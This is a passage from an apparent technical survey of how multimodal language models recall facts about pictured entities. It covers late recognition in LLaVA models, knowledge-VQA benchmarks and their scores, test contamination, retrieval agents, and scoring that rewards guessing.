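*Too Late to Recall* traces the loss to the order in which a language model processes its input, which passes through a stack of layers one after another. In text-only models, the early layers do much of the fact retrieval at the point where an entity's name appears. After the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", for example, they add associated information such as "Argentina". When a LLaVA model is given a photo of the glacier instead of its name, the visual tokens look very different from word vectors, and the glacier's identity becomes clear only in the middle layers, after the input has passed the early ones.

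The researchers tested this explanation on five of the models. In the three LLaVA models, the early layers contributed little to correct answers from pictures, although they were important in the language models that LLaVA is built on. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or nothing, the early layers mattered for both pictures and names.

They also trained simple classifiers to tell which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed from a layer's internal state. For the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. For the other two, they did well throughout. This matches the explanation, although recognising a kind of thing may take fewer layers than recognising one particular glacier.

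In the most direct test, the researchers took, for each LLaVA model, 100 questions that it had answered wrongly but its language model had answered correctly. They copied the output of the language model's early layers into the LLaVA model while it was answering. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the output to random positions. The researchers reported the range of layers that worked best, which inflates the result. Even so, about two-thirds of the errors remained, so late recognition is probably one of several causes of the loss.

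Cohen and colleagues also found late recognition in LLaVA-1.5-7B. While the model was naming the entity in a picture, they replaced its internal representation of that picture with that of another. When they made the swap before about layer 20 of 32, the model named the substituted entity. Later swaps had no effect, so the information about the entity had already moved to the text tokens. They conclude that the model has too few layers left to look up the fact, whereas *Too Late to Recall* argues that recognition comes after the layers that look up facts. Both accounts fit the finding that the models, when asked for someone's spouse, parent or child, often named the person in the picture.

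Text-only models have a similar weakness. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can answer two questions correctly on their own but fail a question that combines them, such as who the mother of the transistor's inventor was. Even when the model has found the intermediate answer, its later layers often don't use it. A question about a pictured church has the same structure, with the church's identity as the intermediate answer.

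*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* detects these failures using classifiers that read the internal states of a LLaVA model. The classifiers flagged unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy. The paper then used classifiers trained on other datasets to decide which OK-VQA questions the model should answer. The model answered 66.6% of them and got 39.2% of those wrong. When the decision was based on the model's confidence in its wording, it answered 58.0% and got 42.1% of those wrong.

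### Models that reason before answering

If the model works out the name too late in its layers, writing the name down should help, because the model then processes it from the first layer. The reasoning columns in the table above mostly support this. Pixtral-Large's gap shrank from 12 points to one, GPT-4o's disappeared, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's halved. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better from the picture than its language model did from the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve, partly because its answers became less orderly.

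*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers a different explanation for why models do worse with images. It compares ordinary text with pictures of the same text. Its analysis of more than 5,000 errors found that models wrote less and skipped reasoning steps when the input was a picture, but it found no damage to perception or knowledge retrieval. Skipped reasoning cannot explain the main results of *Too Late to Recall*, where both models had to answer in a few words without reasoning. A picture of a sentence also contains the entity's name, so the model only has to read it. But skipped reasoning may well add to the gap when answer length is not restricted.

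*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words with pictures of what they mean, a task closer to INFOSEEK's. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one replacement and by about 20 with more. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra input does not explain the drop.

For models that always reason before answering, most errors now seem to happen at recognition. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE. Another language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged that the tested model had mistaken the entity for a different one in 76.3% of cases. When the researchers put the correct name in those questions, the models answered 84.9% of them correctly. So about 65% of all errors (0.763 × 0.849) concerned facts that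 the models could produce once given the entity's name. In another 24% of errors, the models had not mistaken the entity.

These shares may not hold for INFOSEEK, because ViQuAE's questions often contain clues to the answer. Qwen3.5-9B named the entity in only 41.6% of ViQuAE's test images but answered 55.9% of the knowledge questions about them, so some of its correct answers did not depend on recognising the entity. INFOSEEK's human-written questions have fewer such clues and ask about rarer details, so failures of recall are probably more common.

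Min and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B to name what it sees, without using factual questions or any entities from the tests. Its naming score on ViQuAE rose from 41.6% to 45.4%, and its score on the knowledge questions rose from 55.9% to 58.3%. The gain is small, but it supports the view that the model already stored some facts it had failed to use because it did not recognise what was in the image.

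Recognition itself depends on stored knowledge. Min and colleagues studied pictures whose subjects a model named correctly in some of eight attempts but not in others. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning in a failed attempt, just before its first wrong guess, and let it continue. A general description of the picture raised the share of correct names by 2.1 points, while a distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised it by 13.3 points. The clues were strong hints, since the researchers kept only those from which a language model could name the entity without the picture. But a model that names Saint Peter after reading about the keys had already stored the link between them. It had failed to detect the keys or to use that link, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would count this as missing knowledge about Saint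 Peter.

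## What raised the scores: larger language models, training data and retrieval

A system's score can rise without its multimodal model learning any new facts. Its builders can give a larger language model a text description of the picture, train on the benchmark's own questions, or let the system look up the answer. The best OK-VQA score has more than doubled since 2019, and builders have used all three methods. The table gives VQA accuracy on the test questions.

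| Year | System | How it answers | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MUTAN with ArticleNet | Picks from a list, with sentences from Wikipedia | 27.8 |
| 2020 | KRISP | Picks from a list, with a network of stored facts | 38.9 |
| 2021 | PICa | GPT-3 reads a caption of the picture | 48.0 |
| 2022 | KAT | Combines GPT-3's output with facts from Wikidata | 54.4 |
| 2022 | PaLI-17B | Multimodal model, fine-tuned on OK-VQA | 64.8 |
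| 2023 | PaLI-X | Multimodal model, fine-tuned on OK-VQA | 66.1 |
| 2024 | PaliGemma 2, 28 billion parameters | Multimodal model, fine-tuned on OK-VQA | 71.2 |
| 2026 | SCoRe | A small language model reads captions and retrieved text | 55.7 |

The 2026 score is lower because SCoRe's answering model has only seven billion parameters and was not trained on OK-VQA. PaliGemma 2's 71.2 is about what a model with only an average adult's knowledge would score.

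On A-OKVQA, GPV-2 scored 40.7 on direct answers and 53.7% on multiple choice in 2022. The largest PaliGemma 2 scored 71.2 and 87.0% on the validation questions, which are somewhat easier. Its direct-answer score is well above Whitehouse and colleagues' estimate for a typical person. On INFOSEEK's generated questions, PaLI-X scored 22.1 in 2023 after fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 33.2 in 2026 without fine-tuning or tools, and systems that retrieve text from Wikipedia have scored in the forties.

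Google still reported OK-VQA and A-OKVQA scores in December 2024, among results on more than 30 tasks in *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Susano Pinto and colleagues, 2024). Developers are meant to fine-tune this family of models for particular uses, so the scores show how well the models adapt to a task and don't directly test the knowledge they had before fine-tuning.

### Language models that never see the picture

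PICa, the system that Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, built, replaces the picture with words:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in a sentence, for example one about people with umbrellas in a snowy parking lot. A second program adds tags that name things in the picture.
2. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, receives a short instruction, up to 16 solved examples, the caption, the tags and the question.
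3. GPT-3 writes the answer.

If the question is about the warmest temperature at which this weather can happen, GPT-3 has to supply the fact that snow needs roughly freezing temperatures, because the caption doesn't contain it.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples and how they chose them. The second row of the table shows the result with examples whose questions and pictures most resembled those of the test question. In that version, GPT-3 also answered each question five times, with a different prompt each time, and the system kept the answer with the highest probability according to GPT-3.

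| Solved examples per prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, one prompt | 16.4 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 43.3 |
| Similar examples, five prompts | 17.1 | 40.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 48.0 |

GPT-3's weights were the same throughout, so none of these differences reflects a change in its stored knowledge. A single random example doubled the score, mainly by showing GPT-3 what an answer should look like, since it can hardly have contained facts that helped with thousands of other questions. The score of 17.1 without examples therefore greatly understates GPT-3's knowledge. Similar examples may also supply the answer itself, because nearly half of OK-VQA's test answers appear in the training set, and a similar training question may have the same answer.

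The captions also limited the score. GPT-3 scored 30.1 without any description of the picture, 46.9 with machine-written captions, and 53.3 with five human-written captions per picture. GPT-3 therefore had the knowledge to answer at least another 6% or so of the questions, but the machine-written captions left out information needed to answer them.

*Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* tested the effect of the language model's size more directly. It fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on OK-VQA, all pretrained on the same text and given the same kind of captions.

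| T5's parameters | 60 million | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA score | 29.2 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 47.9 |

Each doubling of the language model's size added about 2.5 points on average, with no sign of levelling off. A larger model can store more facts from the same text, which probably explains much of the gain, but it also understands questions better and makes better guesses. The largest T5 matched PICa, which uses GPT-3, a model about 15 times larger. This is probably because T5 was trained on all of OK-VQA's training questions, while GPT-3 was given at most 16 examples in a prompt.

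The same study compared captions with image features as inputs to two BERT-based models of about the same size. On OK-VQA, the caption model scored 32.5 and the image model 29.6. After both had also trained on ordinary VQA questions, their scores were nearly equal, at 36.0 and 35.7. On ordinary VQA, the image model led by six points, 65.8 to 59.6. A caption loses much of what the picture shows, which matters more when the answer is in the picture. One OK-VQA question asks how the meat was cooked. The caption doesn't mention this, but the image model could recognize that the meat was grilled.

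A high score for a caption system is therefore evidence of what the language model knows, but it is little evidence of whether a multimodal model could recall the same facts when given the picture. A low score is harder to interpret because the caption may have omitted the detail the question was about.

### Which model supplied the knowledge?

More recent caption systems combine several models, which makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge the score reflects. *Boosting Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Structured Context Reasoning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCoRe, listed in the first table. Software first describes the picture through captions, object labels and any text it contains, and a search program finds related passages. DeepSeek-V3 then selects the relevant parts, adds its own knowledge about the question, and condenses everything into fact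 triples like those in FVQA. Mistral-7B, a far smaller language model, uses the triples to answer.

Liu and colleagues added these stages one at a time, without using any OK-VQA training questions as examples. Mistral-7B scored 47.5 from the picture descriptions, 49.0 with the retrieved passages, 51.2 after DeepSeek-V3's selection and 52.1 with the triples. Adding sixteen training questions as examples raised the full system's score to 55.7. It scored 54.9 on A-OKVQA's direct-answer validation questions.

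Liu and colleagues' comparison lists the system under Mistral-7B, but some of the facts came from DeepSeek-V3. The selection stage added 2.2 points, and part of that gain may come from DeepSeek-V3's own knowledge. The score of 55.7 is fair for the whole system but overstates Mistral-7B's own knowledge.

### Multimodal models fine-tuned on the dataset

PaLI-17B answers from the image without a caption or a search. *PaLI* (2022) takes its OK-VQA result, together with Flamingo's, as a sign that a large general-purpose model can use outside knowledge without special training for it. Neither model retrieved anything, so the facts must have been in the weights. But PaLI-17B was fine-tuned on OK-VQA and Flamingo was given 32 examples from it, so both had seen the dataset's style of question and answer.

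Much larger models don't always score clearly higher on OK-VQA, which suggests that the scores don't mainly reflect how many facts a model stores. *PaLI-X* (2023) reports 66.1 for its 55-billion-parameter model, the same score as PaLM-E, which has 562 billion parameters. The smallest PaliGemma 2 model, with three billion, scored 64.2. It almost certainly stores fewer obscure facts than PaLM-E, but few OK-VQA questions require them.

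Larger models still scored higher within the PaliGemma 2 family, as the table shows for images 224 and 448 pixels wide. Each score is the average of five fine-tuning runs.

| | 3 billion parameters | 10 billion | 28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, 224 pixels | 64.2 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| OK-VQA, 448 pixels | 64.1 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| A-OKVQA direct answer, 224 pixels | 64.2 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| A-OKVQA direct answer, 448 pixels | 67.9 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
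| A-OKVQA multiple choice, 224 pixels | 79.7 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| A-OKVQA multiple choice, 448 pixels | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |

Higher-resolution images made almost no difference on OK-VQA, so a lack of fine visual detail was not limiting these models on that benchmark. The gain from a larger language model there is therefore unlikely to come from better visual perception, though it could come from better language skills as well as from more stored facts. Higher resolution did help on A-OKVQA, especially for the smallest model, perhaps because Schwenk and colleagues chose crowded photographs.

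Fine-tuning settings can change a score more than a tenfold difference in model size does. Steiner and colleagues tried seven learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, and measured OK-VQA accuracy on held-out questions. The 28-billion-parameter model scored between 46.4 and 65.4, and the three-billion-parameter model between 47.2 and 57.6. At the highest learning rate, the small model beat the large one. Each model started every run with the same pre-trained knowledge, so a low score after fine-tuning can result from poor training rather than missing knowledge.

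### Training data that overlaps with the tests

Many developers now include benchmark questions in instruction tuning. InstructBLIP trained on 26 datasets, including OK-VQA, and LLaVA-1.5 trained on both OK-VQA and A-OKVQA. This is legitimate as long as the developers use only the training questions. But OK-VQA is then a familiar task for these models, even if a paper tests them without further training and calls the result "zero-shot", meaning that the models received no examples.

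If Chen and colleagues are right about why InstructBLIP gave vague answers on INFOSEEK, training on one knowledge benchmark can also lower a model's score on another without removing any facts from the model.

Overlap in the images is harder to avoid. OK-VQA's test images come from the validation part of COCO, which provides five human captions for each image. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* points out that some images from the development set of VQA v2, which also uses COCO, reappear in OK-VQA's test set. A model trained on all the public VQA questions has therefore seen some of OK-VQA's test images, along with questions and answers about them. A-OKVQA's images also come from COCO, so a training image in one dataset can be a test image in the other.

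To guard against this, the captioning study left out VQA's development set and retrained its captioning model without OK-VQA's test images. It also marked the 39.0 scored by a rival system, RVL, as contaminated because RVL's training had included OK-VQA test images, but it did not estimate how many points RVL gained from them.

The PICa experiments roughly indicate how much a model could gain from familiar images. A model that remembered all five human captions of a test image would have about the same information that raised GPT-3's score by 6.4 points. This is probably close to the most that such a leak could add, since few models would remember so much about each image. GPT-3 also scored higher when PICa's captioning model was trained on COCO's training images than when it was trained on captions from the web (46.9 against 44.0). That gain involved no test images and came from captions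 better suited to photographs of the same kind.

Training on a test image helps a model recognise what the image shows but doesn't teach it the outside fact needed to answer the question. Training on the test question and its answer is worse, because the model can then repeat the answer. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) explain in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of multimodal tests, that this is hard to rule out because developers now train on data from across the web that outsiders usually cannot inspect. Researchers therefore have to look for signs of leakage afterwards.

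One check for contamination searches the training text for word sequences from the test. This works poorly for OK-VQA because its questions average only eight words, so two people can easily write the same one by chance. Marino and colleagues count only 12,591 different questions among the 14,055. A text search also cannot find a copied photograph. Another check hides part of a test item and has the model fill it in. For example, a researcher could remove "magic" from the options for A-OKVQA's question about the man in the small vehicle. A model that restored "magic" would almost certainly have seen the item before, because nothing in the picture or question suggests that word.

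### Encyclopedic-VQA and looking up the answer

Retrieval adds little on OK-VQA, where most of the necessary facts are common. The retrieved passages improved SCoRe by only 1.5 points. Retrieval also does not make up for a weak language model. *FilterRAG* (Sarwar, 2025) combined searches of Wikipedia and DBpedia with GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and scored 36.5, about the same as the 220-million-parameter T5 that was given only captions. The comparison is uneven because only T5 was trained on OK-VQA.

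Retrieval matters much more for questions about particular entities. In the 2026 audit of INFOSEEK, the retrieval system Wiki-PRF scored about twice as high on the original questions as Qwen2.5-VL without retrieval. Researchers usually test such systems on both INFOSEEK and Encyclopedic-VQA, a Google dataset with a similar aim.

*Encyclopedic VQA* introduced 221,000 question-answer pairs about 16,700 species and landmarks. Each pair comes with up to five photographs, which makes about a million items. The dataset has its own knowledge base of two million English Wikipedia articles, 20 times as many entries as INFOSEEK's. It also records which section of which article contains each answer, so a system can be evaluated on whether it found the right source as well as on its answer.

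Software generated most of the questions from articles and people checked them, a process similar to the one used for S3VQA. PaLM then replaced the subject's name with a general term, so "Where is the Église Saint-Cannat located?" became a question about "this church".

About 22,000 questions need two steps. The researchers looked for questions whose answer is the subject of a Wikipedia article, such as "spotted hyena". They generated a second question about that subject, and PaLM joined the two into one. They kept the joined question only if PaLM, when shown both original questions and answers, gave the second answer. The hyena is not in the picture, so a system that has identified the pictured animal must still find out about the hyena to answer.

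PaLI, then the best model on OK-VQA, answered 13.0% of Encyclopedic-VQA's questions correctly from its weights. A prototype that identified the subject with an online image search engine reached 48.8% on the one-step questions, and a system with perfect retrieval reached 87.0%. The prototype may have had an easier task than it would with new photographs, because the landmark photographs come from Wikimedia Commons, a public image collection, and the search engine may have found the same pictures with their names.

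#### Finding the right article

A retrieval system has to match a photograph and a question with a text. The one that Liu and colleagues use turns the question's words and the picture into a list of vectors and compares it with another list for each article title. The score for a title t is

S = Σ_x max_y (Q_x · T_y)

where Q_x is one of the vectors for the question and picture, and T_y is one of the vectors for the title. For each Q_x, the system finds the title vector that matches it best, and it then adds up these best matches. The picture of a church can thus match a church's name while the question's words match other parts of the title. The system first picks the best titles, then scores the passages of those articles in the same way. It never compares the question with passages from the rest of Wikipedia, which saves time, but it cannot recover if the right title is missing from the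 first selection.

*Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* (2025) introduced Wiki-PRF, in which a multimodal model chooses tools to process the picture and question before the search, then filters the retrieved text. The model learned both steps through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

#### Models that decide when to search

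Some newer systems let the model choose how often to search. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) describes the usual procedure for questions in text. In each turn t, the model either answers or writes a search query q_t. The search function F then returns

o_t = F(q_t; x, C)

where x is the question, C is the collection of texts and o_t is what the search found. The model reads o_t before its next turn. When it finally gives an answer, it receives a reward that depends on whether the answer matches one of the references. Nobody has to label which questions need a search, because the model learns that from the rewards.

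For the photograph of Dominus Flevit, such a system could search with the picture to get the church's name, then search for that name and "architect", and answer "Antonio Barluzzi". For a question about the architect's other buildings, it could search again.

Multimodal versions differ in what they let the model choose. In *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026), the model can answer after a text search, refine its query, or declare that it cannot answer. *Reason Before You Retrieve* (2026) trains an agent based on Qwen2-VL-7B to plan its searches and select which parts of the knowledge base to look in. The agent in *Learning to Search* also decides in each turn whether it needs more information. The paper counts a retrieval as successful if the right article turned up in any turn, so a system that searches five times has more chances to succeed than one that searches once.

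Rewarding a model only for correct answers also encourages guessing, because a wrong guess gets no reward, the same as declining to answer, and a guess is sometimes right. The final score then includes those lucky guesses, as it does for models without retrieval.

When a system can search, its accuracy measures its access to knowledge but doesn't show how much comes from the model's own memory. Suppose one agent answers 40% of the questions from memory and gets three-quarters of them right, then searches for the rest and gets half of them right. It scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%. A second agent that searches every time and gets 60% right has the same score, but may have none of the facts in memory. Reporting how often each agent searched, and its accuracy with and without search, would distinguish the two agents.

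### What makes two scores comparable

Saha and colleagues report 39.4% on OK-VQA for a system guided by the language model Llama 3.3. The best system trained on the whole OK-VQA training set had the same score when Yang and colleagues published their results in 2021. The two scores are hard to compare because Saha and colleagues tested their system differently. They used only questions whose main answer was among the 500 most frequent, added paraphrased versions, held out a fifth of the images for testing, and counted exact matches with a single answer. Common answers make the task easier and exact matching makes it harder, so it isn't clear which system the comparison favours.

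Labels such as "zero-shot" can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues group SCoRe's score of 52.1 with PICa's 17.1 because neither system saw solved OK-VQA examples. But SCoRe's language model, Mistral-7B, received sample questions and answers that software had generated from captions, while PICa's GPT-3 received none. The 35-point gap is therefore not evidence that Mistral-7B knows more than GPT-3.

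INFOSEEK scores depend as much on the choice of questions as on the scoring method. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports exact-match accuracy on the human-written validation questions only. PaLI-X scored about half as high on the human-written questions as on the generated ones. Strict exact matching would also reject some dates that INFOSEEK's rules accept.

To compare two scores, a reader therefore needs to know:

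- **The questions.** This means the dataset's version, whether the researchers used validation or test questions, and any they removed or rewrote.
- **The scoring.** A rule's name is not enough, since "exact match" may or may not include aliases, stemming and tolerances for numbers.
- **The prompt.** The number of examples, how the researchers chose them and how many attempts the model had were together worth more than 30 points for GPT-3.
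- **The training.** A model may have trained on the dataset's own questions, on related ones, or on the test images with other questions.
- **Every source of knowledge.** A system may include a captioning model, a second language model or a search engine. If it retrieves text, its score without retrieval on the same questions shows how much its answering model could do from memory.

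## Whether a correct answer reflects stable knowledge

OK-VQA, A-OKVQA and INFOSEEK give a model credit for each answer to one question about one photograph. A correct answer may be a lucky guess, or it may depend on the wording or the photograph. A model might answer "Who designed this church?" but not "Who was this building's architect?", or recognise the church from the front but not from the garden. INFOSEEK often pairs a question with several photographs, but its score averages over them. When BLIP2 gave the right country for 2 of 11 photographs of Amberd, both answers counted as correct, whether or not they were guesses.

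### Accuracy rewards guessing

All three benchmarks normally give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. Suppose models A and B each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, but B declines 50 of the others because it is unsure. Both score 40%. If B instead guessed on those 50 and got a tenth of them right, its score would rise to 45%.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | F-score |
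|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 80% | 53 |
| Model B, guessing | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 45 |

Guessing raises B's accuracy by five points, although it now gives 55 wrong answers instead of 10 and knows nothing more than before.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of text questions whose answers a grader marks as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They wanted a model to answer as many questions as it could and leave the ones it was not confident about. Later tests with images adopted the same three grades and often report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this simplifies to

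F = 2c / (1 + a)

Guessing on one more question raises the F-score only if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For model B, that threshold is about 27%. The F-score therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards some guesses that are more likely wrong than right.

### SimpleVQA: correct, wrong or not attempted

In *SimpleVQA*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the three grades to score answers to 2,025 short questions about images, half in Chinese and half in English. They adapted some questions from earlier benchmarks and had experts write others about images found through search engines. Each answer had to be unique and unlikely to change over time. They also dropped questions that four multimodal models all answered correctly. GPT-4o graded the answers. About a quarter of the questions concern text in the image, quantities and positions, or logic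 and science, so the overall score does not measure only world knowledge.

The table shows six of the 18 models tested in early 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, but newer models have since replaced them all.

| Percentage of questions | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.8 | 41.2 | 6.0 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
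| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 45.2 | 5.4 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.5 | 41.8 | 9.8 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 45.0 | 7.8 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 39.9 | 52.5 | 7.6 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| Doubao-vision-pro-128k | 39.7 | 39.5 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 44.3 |

The last two models show the same pattern as the invented example. Their accuracy is almost the same, so a test that reported only accuracy would rate them about equal, but InternVL2.5-26B gave wrong answers to 13% more of the questions.

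Cheng and colleagues also gave eight models the questions without the images, when declining is usually the sensible response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 90.8% of the questions, answered 2.0% correctly and got 7.2% wrong. DeepSeek-R1 declined only 36.3% and got 53.6% wrong, but it also answered 10.1% correctly, the highest accuracy of the eight.

For 569 of the harder questions, Cheng and colleagues tested recognition of what an image shows separately from knowledge about it. For example, they paired "In what year was the person in the image born?" with a simpler question asking who the person was. Supplying the answer to the simpler question raised accuracy on the original questions from 56.2% to 61.7% for GPT-4o, from 51.7% to 64.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and from 55.4% to 70.0% for the largest InternVL2.5 model. The models still missed 30–38% of the questions when told what the picture showed.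 Cheng and colleagues attribute those errors to missing background knowledge, although some may come from reasoning or from the grading.

### WorldVQA: only the name

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,500 questions to test whether a model can name what a picture shows, such as a species, a landmark or a logo, without asking for any further fact about it. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. The researchers excluded images containing text that revealed the answer. They also compared the images with two very large web collections and replaced near-duplicates, often with video frames, so that models could not rely on remembering a captioned photograph.

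They tested the models in January 2026 and excluded questions about people from the overall scores, because some models refuse to identify anyone.

| Percentage of questions | Correct | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 26.7 |
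| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 0.0 | 23.5 |

WorldVQA's low scores are partly by design. The researchers removed every question that five leading models all answered correctly, and all five failed on the same 28% of the remaining questions. Moonshot AI, which built WorldVQA, also makes Kimi K2.5. Newer models may do better, but small ones still score low. In November 2026, Min and colleagues reported 20.5% for Qwen3.5-9B.

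Most models almost never declined to answer, even though they were wrong more than half the time. To test whether the models could identify their likely errors, Zhou and colleagues had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They then grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always gave 95% confidence and was right 45% of the time would have an error of 50 points.

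Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 37.9 points, followed by GPT-5.1 at 42.3, Gemini 3 Pro at 44.0 and Qwen3-VL-235B at 69.0. Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95% in more than 85% of cases. GPT-5.1 was the only model that often reported low confidence, which fits its higher rate of declining to answer. Because confidence matched accuracy so poorly, a rule such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" would remove few of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers.

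*KnowHal* (2026) has separate questions on the identity of the entity in an image, visible attributes such as colour and shape, and facts about the entity from Wikipedia. It includes only facts with one clear answer that should not change over time. Because the questions are separate, researchers can compare a model's factual errors with its identification errors.

### FACTS Multimodal: complete and free of errors

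A one-word answer is more likely to be right by luck than a full explanation. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests from Google, one of which, FACTS Multimodal, grades longer answers about images. It has 711 public questions and 811 private ones, which developers cannot see or train on.

Human annotators listed the relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential. One question shows a locomotive and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The essential facts are its name (Sonora-Baja California 2203) and the year 1949. An automated judge then gives two verdicts:

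- **Coverage:** whether the answer includes the essential facts.
- **No contradiction:** whether everything in the answer is consistent with the listed facts, the image and common knowledge.

An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both the coverage test and the no-contradiction test. One model named the locomotive correctly but gave 1939 for the model line and 1945 for the engine itself, so it failed both. Another gave all four essential facts about a mural but got the position and colour of the artist's signature wrong, so it failed only the no-contradiction test. A model that declines to answer avoids contradictions but fails on coverage, so the accuracy score gives no credit for admitting ignorance. The separate no-contradiction score does show which models make fewer false statements, though.

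The last column below comes from FACTS Parametric, another test in the suite, which has 2,104 text questions that models answer from memory.

| Percentage | Accurate | No contradiction | Coverage | Text questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9 | 58.8 | 67.7 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 57.3 | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 64.7 | 59.9 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 16.0 |
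| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest score of 21 models in March 2026, at 46.9%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. The margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

FACTS Multimodal is a weak measure of how many facts a model stores. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by 40 points on the text questions but by less than three on the image questions, probably because many of the image questions ask for a description, a reading of a chart or an inference about a scene. Grok 4 did better than GPT-5 on the text questions but had the lowest image score in the table, mostly because it made so many false statements.

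Based on its published precision and recall, the judge also passed answers less often than human raters did, by about 22% on coverage and 9% on contradictions. The true scores are therefore probably somewhat higher.

### MMStableBench: the same fact under six conditions

None of these tests checks whether a model gives the same answer when the photograph or the wording changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built MMStableBench to measure this in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They asked models from four families about 205,194 facts on species and landmarks, using text alone and two prompt formats. They kept a fact only if all four families answered correctly in both formats. About a tenth of the facts passed, and 19,452 remained after further checks, 13,420 about species and 6,032 about landmarks.

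The models answered a four-option question about each fact under six conditions. The reference condition used one photograph and one wording. Each of the other five changed one thing, using a closer photograph, a more distant one, a paraphrase, a translation, or a new order of the options.

Shi and colleagues report accuracy in the reference condition and two measures of stability. The first, the margin retention score (MRS), starts from the numerical score the model gives each option. The option with the highest score is the model's answer, and its lead over each rival is a margin. D is the largest share of any margin that the model loses when the condition changes, or zero if no margin shrinks. Then

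MRS = 1 / (1 + D)

If the answer scored 4 points above the next-best answer and the change reduces that lead by 1 point, D is 0.25 and MRS is 0.8. If the change removes the whole lead, MRS is 0.5. The researchers estimate D from the model's internal state at three depths and average the results.

The second measure, support-structure stability (KSS), covers only questions the model answered correctly in the reference condition. It divides the model's internal state into 64 blocks and estimates how strongly each block favours the correct answer over its closest rival. If d_b is the support from block b in the reference condition and d′_b is the support in the new one, then

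KSS = 2 Σ min(d_b, d′_b) / (Σ d_b + Σ d′_b)

If the support from two blocks changes from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, KSS is 2 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 0.5. The total support is the same, but it comes from different parts of the model.

| Model | Accuracy | Average MRS | MRS with options reordered | Average KSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.894 | 0.927 | 0.855 | 0.921 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.870 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.930 |
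| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.868 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.801 | 0.761 | 0.452 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.771 | 0.861 | 0.713 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.681 | 0.890 | 0.789 | 0.911 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.659 | 0.770 | 0.613 | 0.913 |

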